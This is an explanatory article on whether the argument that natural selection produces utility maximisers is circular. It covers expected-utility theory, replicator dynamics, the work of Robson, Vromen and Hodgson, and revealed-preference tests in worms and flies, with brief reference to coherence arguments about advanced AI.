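# Is it circular to argue that natural selection produces utility maximisers?

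## Utility, fitness and selection

A utility maximiser is an agent that chooses whichever available option scores highest on some fixed scale of value, or highest on average when the outcome depends on chance. Economists, philosophers and some researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) have argued that natural selection, or competition that works like it, produces agents of this kind. Critics reply that many of these arguments are circular because they assume maximisers from the start, and so cannot explain where maximisers come from.

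The economists Robson and Samuelson (2026) make a recent version of the positive case in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*. They begin with the fact that everyone alive descends from ancestors who survived and reproduced. Differences in preferences lead to differences in behaviour, and so in population growth, until people whose preferences bring the fastest growth make up almost the whole population. Whether this kind of argument explains utility maximisation or presupposes it depends on what "utility" means and on what the model of selection includes from the start.

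### Preference and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". This differs from a plain desire, which concerns only one thing, and from the claim that X is objectively better than Y. Some economists use the word to mean only the pattern in an agent's choices.

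A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such a function exists for a finite list of outcomes if and only if the agent's ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that she can compare any two outcomes. Transitive means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. A ranking that meets both conditions puts the outcomes in order, and the utility function simply numbers them to match.

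Utilities of this sort only rank outcomes, which is not enough when choices involve chance. Averaging utilities is meaningful only if the gaps between them are meaningful too. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes with utilities of 2 or 4, and another to outcomes with utilities of 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 would keep the outcomes in the same order, but the second toss would then average 5 and look better.

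Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure the gaps: see how much risk the agent will accept. Their tool is the lottery, an option that leads to several outcomes with known probabilities. If a lottery gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is the average

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Von Neumann and Morgenstern then asked what an agent's preferences among lotteries must be like for this formula to describe them. They took it that the agent cares only about the final chances of each outcome, and not about the number of draws it takes to settle the matter. In the form now usual, the axioms are these:

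- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, then some gamble between A and C, with a high enough chance of A, is better than B for certain, and some other gamble between them, with a high enough chance of C, is worse.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and some third thing to the same gamble with B in A's place.

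The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that an agent's preferences obey these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If u is such a function, the others are exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is positive, so only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

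The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the construction with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Her utility function u assigns 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that sends her to Cardiff with probability p and otherwise to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between the two when p = 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

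So far she has only supplied data. Now she chooses between two new tickets. One gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, with expected utility 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The other gives a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, with expected utility 0.4. If she obeys the axioms, she takes the second. To her, Bangkok is as good as a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff, and independence lets her swap one for the other in the first ticket. That ticket then gives a 37.5 per cent chance of Cardiff, which is worse than 40 per cent. This reasoning doesn't depend on any number in her head. On a scale from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4 and the tickets 2.5 and 2.6, so the second would still rank higher. If she takes the first ticket, she has broken an axiom, and no utility function makes expected utility fit all her choices.

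The theorem is conditional on its axioms. It does not prove that this traveller, or any person, animal or firm, obeys them. Nor does it show that an agent who obeys them consults a utility function, since the theorist constructs the function afterwards from the agent's preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson discuss the same gap in a later theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives both probabilities and utilities from choices. The derived numbers need not match what the agent really believes and wants, and a different formula might describe her psychology better. Steele and Stefánsson think that inference to the best explanation nonetheless favours taking the numbers as her real beliefs and desires. They may be right, but that inference needs support from outside the theorem, because the rival formulas fit the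 same choices.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call the traditional economic approach to preferences "creationist". In that approach, economists propose axioms, judge how plausible they are, and derive the consequences. An evolutionary account is supposed to add the missing explanation of why creatures with such preferences should have displaced those without them.

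### Three notions of utility

Robson and Robalino adopt Robson and Samuelson's division of utility into three notions, each of which includes the previous one and adds to it.

Representational utility is merely a way of describing behaviour. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes only this kind of utility. An agent with representational utility is an as-if maximiser, meaning an observer can describe its choices as maximising a utility function, whatever goes on inside it. Substantive utility is a quantity inside the agent that drives its choices. In animals, it exists as neural activity in the brain. Hedonic utility is substantive utility that the agent also feels, as pleasure or something like it.

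Economists moved from the richest of these notions to the thinnest. Jeremy Bentham equated utility with pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists before the twentieth century explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure and derived preference from it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and used rankings instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, but most economists did not follow him. The utility function of modern decision theory no longer refers to pleasure. Arguing that selection made utility a real quantity inside the agent requires a different kind of evidence, which Robson and Robalino look for in recordings from monkeys' brains.

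An organism can have representational utility without substantive utility, as a cactus shows. Robert A. Wilson uses the cactus to illustrate what the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha calls agential thinking, in a review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Biologists treat the cactus as an agent with the goal of surviving, and its spines as a strategy against the animals that would eat it. One could then give "grow spines" a higher number than "stay bare" and describe the plant as taking the option with the higher number. This is representational utility, though of a very thin sort, since growing spines is barely a choice. The cactus has no substantive utility because it has no brain and nothing in it weighs the two options.

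"Selection produces utility maximisers" may therefore be a modest claim about behaviour or an ambitious one about what goes on inside the agent. An argument that establishes the modest claim is not yet an argument for the ambitious one.

### Why fitness is not utility

Fitness is the measure of success that determines whether a type's share of a population grows or shrinks. In biology it is usually expected reproductive success, roughly the average number of offspring that carriers of a trait leave. In market models it may be the rate at which a firm or investor accumulates wealth.

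*Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (Schulz, 2014) compares natural selection, which picks the trait with the highest fitness from those present in a population, with an economic agent, who picks the action with the highest utility from those available to her. The formulas look alike, and several writers have treated fitness and utility as nearly the same thing. They are plausibly connected, because an animal that wants what is good for it will tend to do what is good for it, and if its offspring inherit its wants, those wants will spread. Schulz accepts that rankings by fitness and by utility will often agree to some extent.

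Utility and fitness need not agree, though. In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels note that a moth seems to have a built-in utility for flying toward the light, presumably because this brings it into contact with other moths and it cannot assess the benefits of that contact. Whether or not the biology is right, a moth with such a utility does well in terms of utility when it flies into a candle, but very badly in terms of fitness. Schulz also points to human cases, since in a species that learns from its neighbours, a preference for whatever is popular or entertaining can spread even when it does the people who have it no biological good.

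Utility also differs from fitness in that it cannot be compared between creatures. A lizard with three expected offspring is fitter than one with two. But a utility of 100 does not make a creature more successful than one with a utility of 1, because multiplying all of a creature's utilities by 100 changes neither its choices nor its prospects.

Schulz contrasts two cases. Prairie dogs dig tunnels, which even out the temperatures they live with. Biologists can compare the animals' fitness with and without the tunnels and say that the tunnels increase it. In the other case, someone is thinking of buying a new car but instead brings herself to prefer keeping her old car and her savings. Standard theory gives no meaning to the claim that this change increased her utility. Her old and new preferences have separate scales, and a theorist can describe both correctly while using numbers in the hundreds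 for one and fractions for the other. Schulz allows that further assumptions can make the scales comparable, but they are plausible only in some cases. A model of selection has to compare creatures with different preferences. It can compare their fitness but not their utility, so utility never directly determines which type wins.

A third difference is that the agent of economic theory surveys every option and takes the best, whereas selection makes small improvements to what already exists and can stop at a trait that is better than slight variations on it but worse than some very different trait. According to Wilson, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness, and thinks biologists must defend the assumption empirically. He also distinguishes attributing goals to organisms, which are products of selection, from attributing goals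 to the process of selection, which he thinks often leads to confusion. It would certainly be a mistake to argue that selection is a kind of maximiser and that its products must therefore be maximisers too.

### What a selection model contains

A model of selection needs four things. The first is a set of competing types, the kinds of agent that the modeller includes. The second is inheritance, which makes a type's successors resemble it; in a market, a firm may keep its own rule of conduct or copy a rival's. The third is fitness, the measure of success. The fourth is a dynamic, a rule that turns differences in fitness into changes in each type's share of the population.

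The standard dynamic is the replicator equation. Let xᵢ be the share of type i in the population, wᵢ its fitness, and W the average fitness of the whole population, with each type weighted by its share. When generations follow one another in steps, the share of type i in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ · wᵢ / W

A type grows as a share of the population when its fitness is above the average and shrinks when it is below. In continuous time, with fᵢ as the growth rate of type i and F as the average growth rate, the same idea reads

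dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − F)

Robson and Robalino give a numerical example with two types. Option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. Option B yields one with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3, an average of 4/3. One type assigns higher utility to A and always chooses it, while the other does the same with B. Reproduction is asexual, offspring inherit their parent's preference exactly, and the population is so large that individual luck averages out.

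If each type starts as half the population, average fitness is 1/2 × 5/3 + 1/2 × 4/3 = 3/2, and the A-choosers' share in the next generation is 1/2 × (5/3) ÷ (3/2) = 5/9, or about 56 per cent. The ratio of A-choosers to B-choosers grows by a factor of 5/4 every generation, so A-choosers make up 75 per cent of the population after five generations, 90 per cent after ten and nearly 99 per cent after twenty. If they start as one in a thousand, they become the majority in the thirty-first generation.

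This calculation doesn't use the utilities. The A-choosers might give A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 9, or 1,000 and 0, and their share would grow at the same rate, because selection acts on the offspring that follow from their choices. A third type that has no preferences and takes A by reflex would also leave 5/3 offspring on average. It would grow as fast as the A-choosers, so the equation gives no reason to expect a type with a utility function to replace it. For a utility function to be an advantage, the model would need something else, such as circumstances in which the reflex goes wrong.

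The replicator equation can change how common a type is, but it cannot introduce a type that was absent, because if xᵢ is zero, then xᵢ′ is zero as well. A modeller who wants new types must add mutation as a separate assumption and decide which mutants are possible. The winning type is therefore always one the modeller allowed, and the charge of circularity begins with how the maximisers came to be included.

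## What the charge of circularity says

Put in steps, the evolutionary argument for utility maximisation runs as follows:

1. Individuals in a population differ in how they choose, and their offspring tend to choose as they do.
2. These differences in choice lead to differences in fitness.
3. Types with above-average fitness grow as a share of the population, until the fittest type makes up almost all of it.
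4. The fittest of the competing types is one that maximises a utility function.
5. So selection leaves a population of utility maximisers.

Premises 1 to 3 describe selection in general, and would work equally well in an argument about beetles' wings if "choice" were changed to "colour". Critics can still dispute whether they are true, and economists have long disagreed about how often evolutionary processes settle on the best available type. The charge of circularity, however, concerns premise 4 and how defenders of the argument arrive at it.

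### Vromen's objection and his reply

Jack Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003), raised the objection to a passage on how animals search for food in the economist Arthur Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001). In a model by the biologist Eric Charnov, an animal moves between patches of food. The longer it stays in a patch, the more energy it gains, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, and finding a new patch takes time. The animal does best to leave when its gain per minute there falls to the best overall rate it can achieve. The curve relating minutes to energy plays the same role in this calculation as a utility function does in economics, so Robson says that one can state the theory in terms of an "implicit utility function". He also suggests that foraging problems could explain how animals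 acquired a hedonic utility function, one that they feel as pleasure.

Vromen asks whether it is "question begging" to explain a hedonic utility function by an implicit one, and he answers that it is not. Economists who use economic theory to test economic theory can get an unwelcome result. They might find that individuals who decide in some other way leave more offspring than those who act flexibly and rationally on their preferences. Robson uses the theory to predict where an evolutionary process will end, and that prediction could contradict the usual economic picture of people.

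The foraging example supports Vromen. Replacing "utility" with "energy gained" throughout Charnov's model changes nothing in it. Its premises are about energy and time, whereas Robson's conclusion is about pleasure, so the premises do not already contain the conclusion. The inference from energy and time to pleasure may still fail. Robson himself cites work by John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, who found a simple rule of thumb by which an animal can learn the best overall rate of gain, and which is optimal on average in the long run. An animal could follow such a rule without feeling pleasure.

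Robson also reports a case in which the test partly contradicts standard economics. A simple model of how attitudes to risk evolved produces expected-utility maximisers, but a more general version produces nonstandard preferences, in which an individual's ranking of the options depends on how others fare.

But Vromen's reply answers the charge of circularity only for those parts of economic theory that the modeller has left open to refutation. Later in the same paper he complains that Robson will revise particular assumptions about preferences, beliefs and rationality, but takes for granted that people act more or less rationally on their beliefs and preferences. A model that could produce either expected-utility preferences or some other kind does test expected utility, but it doesn't test whether creatures have preferences and act on them, since they do so in either case.

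### The standard for a circular argument

Philosophers distinguish two ways an argument can be circular. Diego Machuca explains them in *Global Evolutionary Arguments* while discussing a different evolutionary argument, one for the reliability of human reasoning. According to this argument, natural selection shaped how we form beliefs, and creatures with mostly true beliefs survive and reproduce better, so we are justified in trusting our faculties.

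In a logically circular argument, the conclusion is one of the premises. The argument about human reasoning is not circular in this way, but Machuca calls it epistemically circular, a term he takes from the philosopher William Alston. Nobody could be justified in believing its premises without already relying on its conclusion, because people use the faculties in question to learn about evolution and draw inferences from it.

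The argument for utility maximisers does not have this problem. A biologist can count offspring and solve the replicator equation without being a utility maximiser or believing that anyone else is. Even someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, could do both. If the argument is circular, the circularity must come from its particular premises, and a defender may be able to remove it.

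A circular argument can be valid. "It is raining, therefore it is raining" can never lead from a truth to a falsehood, but it doesn't help anyone who doubts that it is raining. According to Machuca, to accuse someone of begging the question is to criticise them for taking a disputed claim for granted. He reports that most philosophers now agree that begging the question is not a logical fallacy, though they disagree about whether the defect lies in the debate or in the support for the conclusion. This suggests testing the evolutionary argument by asking whether someone who doubts that selection produces utility maximisers could accept every premise on other grounds.

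A conclusion can restate a premise and still teach someone something, so the test is less severe than it may sound. In Machuca's example, Ivonne knows that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent is Superman. She learns something when she hears that Clark Kent can fly, although in one sense she already knew that fact. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can be informative in the same way. "These animals obey the axioms" and "these animals choose as if they maximise expected utility" are true in exactly the same cases, but it took a proof to show this. The theorem does not give a reason why selection should have favoured animals that obey the axioms, and a defender who has no independent reason for that has not explained why selection would produce utility maximisers.

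The charge of circularity also depends on whether the argument is meant to justify a belief or to explain a fact. If everyone already agrees that people maximise utility, an evolutionary explanation may start from that fact, just as an account of the evolution of the eye starts from the fact that animals have eyes. But neither explanation can include the trait it explains among the causes of that trait's first appearance.

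Complaints about the evolutionary argument conflate four faults. A defender may assume the conclusion as a premise, include only maximisers among the competitors, fit a utility function to whatever survives, or explain each maximiser by appeal to an earlier one. Only the first is strictly circular, but any of the four is enough to spoil the argument.

### Putting the conclusion among the premises

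Suppose someone argues that selection favours hermit crabs that choose good shells, that a good shell is one with high utility for the crab, and that selection therefore favours crabs that maximise utility. The conclusion depends on the definition of a good shell. Anyone who doubts that crabs maximise utility has no reason to accept that definition, so the argument begs the question.

A defender of the argument can avoid circularity by stating the premises without mentioning utility. Suppose crabs in snug shells leave three offspring on average and crabs in loose shells leave two. Then selection favours crabs that end up in snug shells, however they manage it. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that selection produces utility maximisers. To reach that claim, the defender also has to explain why a utility function would get crabs into snug shells better than, say, a reflex that makes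 them keep moving until the shell stops rattling.

Some of Robson's own remarks invite the charge. He holds that utility arose before any high degree of rationality. Yet he writes that modelling how preferences first evolved requires "a vestige of rationality", and his working hypothesis is that creatures make the simple choices involved rationally. He defines rationality as the extent to which an individual maximises utility while using all available information. By that definition, the creatures in the model already maximise utility to some extent while their preferences are still evolving. Vromen asks how vestiges of an ability could exist before the ability itself had appeared.

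It is fair to assume that creatures pursue what they like when asking which preferences selection favours, such as why they like fruit better than gravel. But that assumption cannot explain why they have a utility function at all. To explain that, Robson compares creatures that have a utility function with creatures that don't, though Vromen objects that one of Robson's models gives creatures the function from the start.

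### Letting only maximisers compete

A model might have three types of squirrel, each of which does whatever gives it the most utility. One type gets the most utility from storing nuts, another from sleeping and the third from chasing rivals. After a few hard winters, the storers make up nearly the whole population, and the modeller concludes that selection produces utility maximisers. But she could have drawn the same conclusion if the winters had been mild and the sleepers had taken over.

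This is not strictly circular, because she does not assume that maximisers outcompete other creatures. Her premises show that storers beat sleepers and chasers, but that is a different conclusion from the one she draws, because every squirrel in the model was a maximiser before the first winter.

She can repair the model by adding squirrels that do not maximise. One might bury every third nut it finds, whatever the season, and another might copy its nearest neighbour. If the storers still take over, the result is some evidence that selection favours maximisers. She also has to say beforehand what would count as not maximising, because under a loose enough definition even the copier maximises something.

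The comparisons that Vromen examines are a weak test of Robson's flexible maximisers, because the rivals are creatures whose genes dictate each choice directly. Vromen finds no evidence that human ancestors ever competed with such creatures. He suggests a more serious rival, a creature with many specialised mental mechanisms for tasks such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators. Circumstances switch these mechanisms on and off, so the creature behaves flexibly even though it has no general ability to compare options. Vromen draws this idea from evolutionary psychology and from the work of Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues on simple rules of thumb.

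Such a creature saves time and effort on recurring problems, but one that weighs its options afresh may do better in new circumstances. Which does better overall depends on how often each kind of problem comes up and how much time and effort deliberation takes. Showing that a maximiser outcompetes an automaton doesn't settle this.

### Fitting the utility function afterwards

An entomologist finds that the surviving beetles on an island all climb the north side of a tree at dusk. She assigns a utility of 1 to climbing the north side and 0 to everything else, and concludes that selection has turned the beetles into utility maximisers. If they had climbed the south side, she would have assigned the 1 to climbing that side instead. She could use the same method to conclude that the extinct beetles, which stayed on the ground, were also utility maximisers.

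Her conclusion follows from the way she assigned the numbers, not from the history of selection on the island. The argument is trivial rather than circular, because her description would fit any beetle.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with a coherent agent, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Robson shows that successful creatures must behave as if they had a certain utility function. Vromen's related objection is that behaviour fixed completely by genes can also meet this condition, so the result doesn't show that the creatures decide in the way Robson has in mind.

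To avoid circularity, the entomologist must choose a utility function before she looks at the behaviour it is supposed to explain. She may estimate it from some of the beetles' choices, provided she tests it on other choices. The traveller's indifference between Bangkok and a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff gave such an estimate, and her choice between the next two tickets could then have refuted the theory. If the entomologist proposes that her beetles maximise warmth, she must predict that they will switch to the south side of the tree on evenings when that side is warmer.

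### Explaining each maximiser by an earlier one

A mill may maximise its profits because its owner worked out that a profit-maximising manager would earn her the most money. The owner may calculate like that because her father worked out that a calculating daughter would best serve his own ends. Both explanations could be true, and neither relies on itself, so they form a regress rather than a circle. But each relies on another maximiser, so however many we add, the series never explains how there came to be any maximisers.

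Vromen finds a regress like this in the work of the economist Gary Becker. In *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), Becker tried to explain how people acquire their tastes while still assuming that they maximise utility. Vromen argues that anyone who explains a taste as the result of a rational choice must say which preferences guided that choice. If another rational choice explains those preferences, then other preferences must have guided it, and so on without end.

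Russell Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, illustrates a single step with a model in Becker's manner. Dabbs treats virtue as human capital, like a skill, that people use to get other things, rather than as a taste in its own right. On this view, a shopkeeper might become honest because honesty attracts the loyal customers she wants. The model doesn't explain why she wants loyal customers or the income they bring.

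One can always stop the regress by treating some basic preferences as given. Economists usually do, and *Where do preferences come from?* points out that rational choice theory explains little about where preferences originate. This is a reasonable way to study choice, but it leaves the basic preferences unexplained. Machuca describes a similar difficulty in justifying trust in human reasoning, since the attempt seems to end in a circle, a regress or an unsupported assumption. An explanation of where preferences come from can avoid this difficulty because it can end in causes that are not preferences.

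Natural selection is a cause of this kind, because some creatures leave more offspring than others without anyone having to choose that outcome. Vromen concludes that Robson's project avoids Becker's regress, since its predictions represent the results of evolution and not anyone's rational choices. Becker had taken this route himself in an earlier paper, from 1976, which Vromen lists among the studies that used evolutionary theory to explain people's preferences.

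Some of the language economists use can reintroduce a chooser. Robson describes nature as a principal and the individual as its agent, much like an employer and an employee. Taken literally, this would make nature one more maximiser that needs explaining. Elsewhere, in a passage that Vromen quotes, Robson explains that "Nature wishes" is shorthand for the claim that individuals who maximise fitness will eventually dominate the population. The metaphor is harmless if an argument still works after this translation, but the regress returns if the argument needs nature to really have wishes.

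### Stability and origin

A modeller can still begin with a population of maximisers to find out whether it would last. She assumes that nearly everyone is a maximiser, adds a few individuals of another type, and works out whether the newcomers spread. This is not circular, because she has not assumed her conclusion that maximisers can persist once they are common. But a type that can persist once it is common may have had no way of becoming common.

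Suppose that animals hunt in random pairs, and do best with a partner who decides in the same way. Two maximisers who hunt together leave 2 offspring each, and so do two animals that follow a fixed routine. In a mixed pair, the maximiser leaves 1.8 offspring and the routine-follower 1.9. If x is the maximisers' share of the population, the average number of offspring for each type is

maximisers: 2x + 1.8(1 − x) = 1.8 + 0.2x

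routine-followers: 1.9x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 0.1x

When almost everyone is a maximiser, x is close to 1, so maximisers leave about 2 offspring and routine-followers about 1.9. If routine-followers start as 1 per cent of the population, they fall to roughly 0.1 per cent after 45 generations, so the population of maximisers is stable.

When maximisers are rare, they leave about 1.8 offspring while routine-followers leave about 2, so they die out even faster. The two types do equally well when 1.8 + 0.2x = 2 − 0.1x, which gives x = 2/3, so maximisers take over only if they already make up more than two thirds of the population. A single mutant maximiser among routine-followers would almost certainly leave no lasting line, although an established population of maximisers could resist any small invasion. Someone who studied only the established population might easily conclude that selection had produced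 it.

Work on the evolution of preferences contains many results about which preferences are stable. Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, survey the conditions under which selection favours *Homo economicus*, the self-interested individual of economics textbooks. The literature suggests that selection does so only in a large population where nobody can see what others prefer, and where people mix so freely that two carriers of a rare new preference hardly ever meet. If such carriers meet more often, selection favours people who also give some weight to a Kantian concern, roughly for what would happen if everyone acted as they do. If everyone knows everyone else's preferences, *Homo economicus* is unstable in virtually all games. These are substantial findings about what people will want, but they do not explain why creatures act on preferences at all,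 because the competitors in these models already do.

A similar limit applies to coherence arguments, which alignment researchers use to argue that advanced AI systems will tend to become expected-utility maximisers. Someone who will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea will be back where she began after three swaps, and three pennies poorer. Researchers conclude from such cases that agents are under pressure to make their preferences consistent. AI Impacts points out that the pressure applies only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart, and that it may often be too weak to matter. This comes close to the charge of circularity, since the argument assumes that agents have preferences and explains only how those preferences become consistent.

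*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different complaint. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly prove that any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The post argues that no such theorems exist. If that is right, the argument is missing a premise, whether or not anyone has assumed a single maximiser.

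To explain how maximisers arose, and not only why they are stable, the modeller has to begin with a population in which they are absent or rare, say what variation could introduce them, and show that they benefit from the change while most of their neighbours are still of another type. If a utility function took many steps to build, the early steps must also have been useful, or at least not too harmful. Vromen thinks it likely that emotions and preferences appeared one at a time, each building on those already there. In that case, an animal that liked only sweet things would need to leave at least about as many offspring as an animal with no likings, long before it had anything like a complete ranking of its options.

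## When any behaviour can be called maximising

If any utility function is allowed, every population contains as-if maximisers, because every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function. The proof takes only a few lines.

### The trivial utility function

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does next, given everything that has happened to it so far. Write a complete history of the agent's life as a sequence of situations and actions:

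h = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₙ, aₙ)

Take any policy π. A history fits π if every action in it is the one that π prescribes at that point. Now define

U(h) = 1 if h fits π, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π always ends up with a history that fits π, whatever situations it happens to meet, so its utility is always 1, and so is its expected utility. No policy can do better, because U never exceeds 1. An agent that departs from π in some situation it has a chance of meeting has a lower expected utility. So π maximises expected utility, and this proof works for any π.

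AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses the example of a creature that just twitches around. Suppose it twitches twice to the left and once to the right, and then lies still. If its utility function assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other, the creature has maximised its utility.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not exclude this function. An observer can detect cyclic preferences only by seeing an agent face the same options more than once. If the outcomes are complete histories, that never happens, because each agent has only one history.

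On this reading, "selection produces as-if maximisers" is true but uninformative, as it was for the beetles on the island. To make the claim informative, its defender must restrict the domain of the utility function, the set of things to which it assigns numbers.

The domain of a utility function can be restricted too much. If it contains only snapshots of the world at a single moment, a runner who won her medal and one who bought an identical medal may end up in the same snapshot, yet most runners care which of these they did. The domain has to include what creatures plausibly want, but be narrow enough that some behaviour would not count as maximising.

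### Hodgson's argument

In *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2012) distinguishes the claim that people maximise explicit payoffs, such as money, from the claim that they maximise utility. He thinks economists confuse the two.

Experimenters can test the first claim, and Hodgson thinks they have refuted it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If both cared only about money, the second would accept any positive offer, so the first would offer the smallest amount possible. In experiments across many cultures, players rarely reached this outcome.

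No such result can refute the second claim. Some people offered $10 for certain or a 2 per cent chance of $1,000 take the $10, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. An economist can reply that they dislike risk, so the $10 gives them more utility. If a diner prefers steak to fish one evening and fish to steak the next, the economist can reply that the diner may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. Even if someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the economist can remove the cycle by saying that Z was not quite the same thing on both occasions. The person then preferred Y to Z₁ and Z₂ to X, which is consistent with preferring X to Y.

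Hodgson writes this as U = f(X, E), where X is what the person consumes and E is everything about the surroundings that might matter. Some part of E always changes between one choice and the next, so f can stay fixed even when the person's choices among the goods in X appear to form a cycle.

Hodgson objects that no observation could ever show that people are not maximising utility. He does not call utility maximisation a tautology, since people might in fact be maximising nothing, whereas "a triangle has three sides" is true by definition. Robson is among those he criticises. Hodgson considers it trivially true that the results of evolution are consistent with some utility function, because one can always find a function that fits. In his view, Robson would need to show that utility maximisation is a useful account of what causes behaviour.

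Hodgson renewed the argument in *Altruism and morality* (2025), an essay on the economist Herbert Gintis. Gintis had helped run the ultimatum experiments and gave up payoff maximisation because of them, but he kept utility maximisation, which he understood as consistency in choice. Gintis and Dirk Helbing wrote that the rational choice model "expresses but does not explain" preferences. Hodgson agrees, and concludes that if the model can express any behaviour, we learn very little from being told that evolution produced creatures that conform to it.

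Hodgson is right that the bare claim "there is some function that this creature maximises" cannot be refuted. But his point about E would apply to every science, because no experiment repeats its conditions exactly. Someone who believes that water boils at 60°C at sea level could blame every contrary result on some difference in conditions. Hodgson notes the resemblance to the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that no hypothesis can be tested alone because every test relies on further assumptions. Scientists deal with this by specifying beforehand which differences matter. An economist who says that a diner's ranking depends on the price and quality of the food, but not on the day of the week, can turn out to be wrong.

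Hodgson also observes that Gary Becker's predictions all depend on assumptions that Becker added to utility maximisation. He means this as a criticism, but it also shows that added assumptions can give a utility theory empirical content.

### What would count against the claim

The claim that an animal maximises utility is testable if it meets three conditions. The observer must describe the outcomes without mentioning the choice, which rules out "whatever it picked". The utility function must stay the same from one choice to the next, and it must predict new choices.

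Let the outcomes be three foods, A, B and C, and suppose an animal reliably takes A over B, B over C and C over A. A utility function u that described these preferences would need

u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A).

The first two inequalities give u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the third, so no assignment of numbers to the three foods satisfies all three. The choices have to be reliable because an animal that valued all three foods equally could choose in a circle by accident and still be maximising. The observer therefore has to rule out ties, for instance by repeating each choice many times.

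Three foods make three pairs, and an animal's choices between them can go eight ways. Six of these fit a ranking of the foods and the other two are cycles, so the claim that the choices fit a ranking excludes only a quarter of the possibilities. It excludes far more when there are more options. Ten options make 45 pairs, and the choices can go 2⁴⁵ ways, or about 35 trillion. Only 10!, or about 3.6 million, of these fit a ranking. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, biologists gave male fruit flies a choice between females from ten inbred strains, two at a time, and the flies' choices formed a consistent ranking of all ten. If a coin toss had settled each pair, the chance of a consistent ranking would have been about one in 9.7 million.

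The worm experiments in the same paper used a stricter test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which covers amounts as well as kinds of food. If more food is always better, no utility function fits the choice of an animal that takes two grains and one berry when it could have had three grains and two berries, even though the animal has not chosen in a circle. The worms passed, choosing between two kinds of bacteria as if they were maximising utility.

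The same species failed a different test in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, which describes experiments with three odours. At certain doses, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The experimenters ruled out the possibility that each worm was consistent and the cycle appeared only in the group. Such a cycle can arise if one worm ranks the odours ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, because two out of three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

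So the worm maximises a utility function over amounts of bacteria but not over doses of these odours. Both findings are informative, and the experimenters could make them only because they had already defined the options.

### A forager that chooses in a circle

A defender of the evolutionary argument might say that selection supplies the restriction. Creatures that spend their lives twitching or running in circles starve, so the survivors must behave as if they valued food or offspring rather than some arbitrary history. This is a fair reply to the objection that a trivial utility function fits any behaviour, but it does not show that the survivors have consistent preferences among the things an observer sees them choose.

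The biologists Alasdair Houston and John McNamara, with M. D. Steer, took up this problem in a 2007 paper on whether we should expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) then showed that an animal can maximise its rate of food gain and still choose intransitively. This happens because the food available now may soon disappear or better food may soon return.

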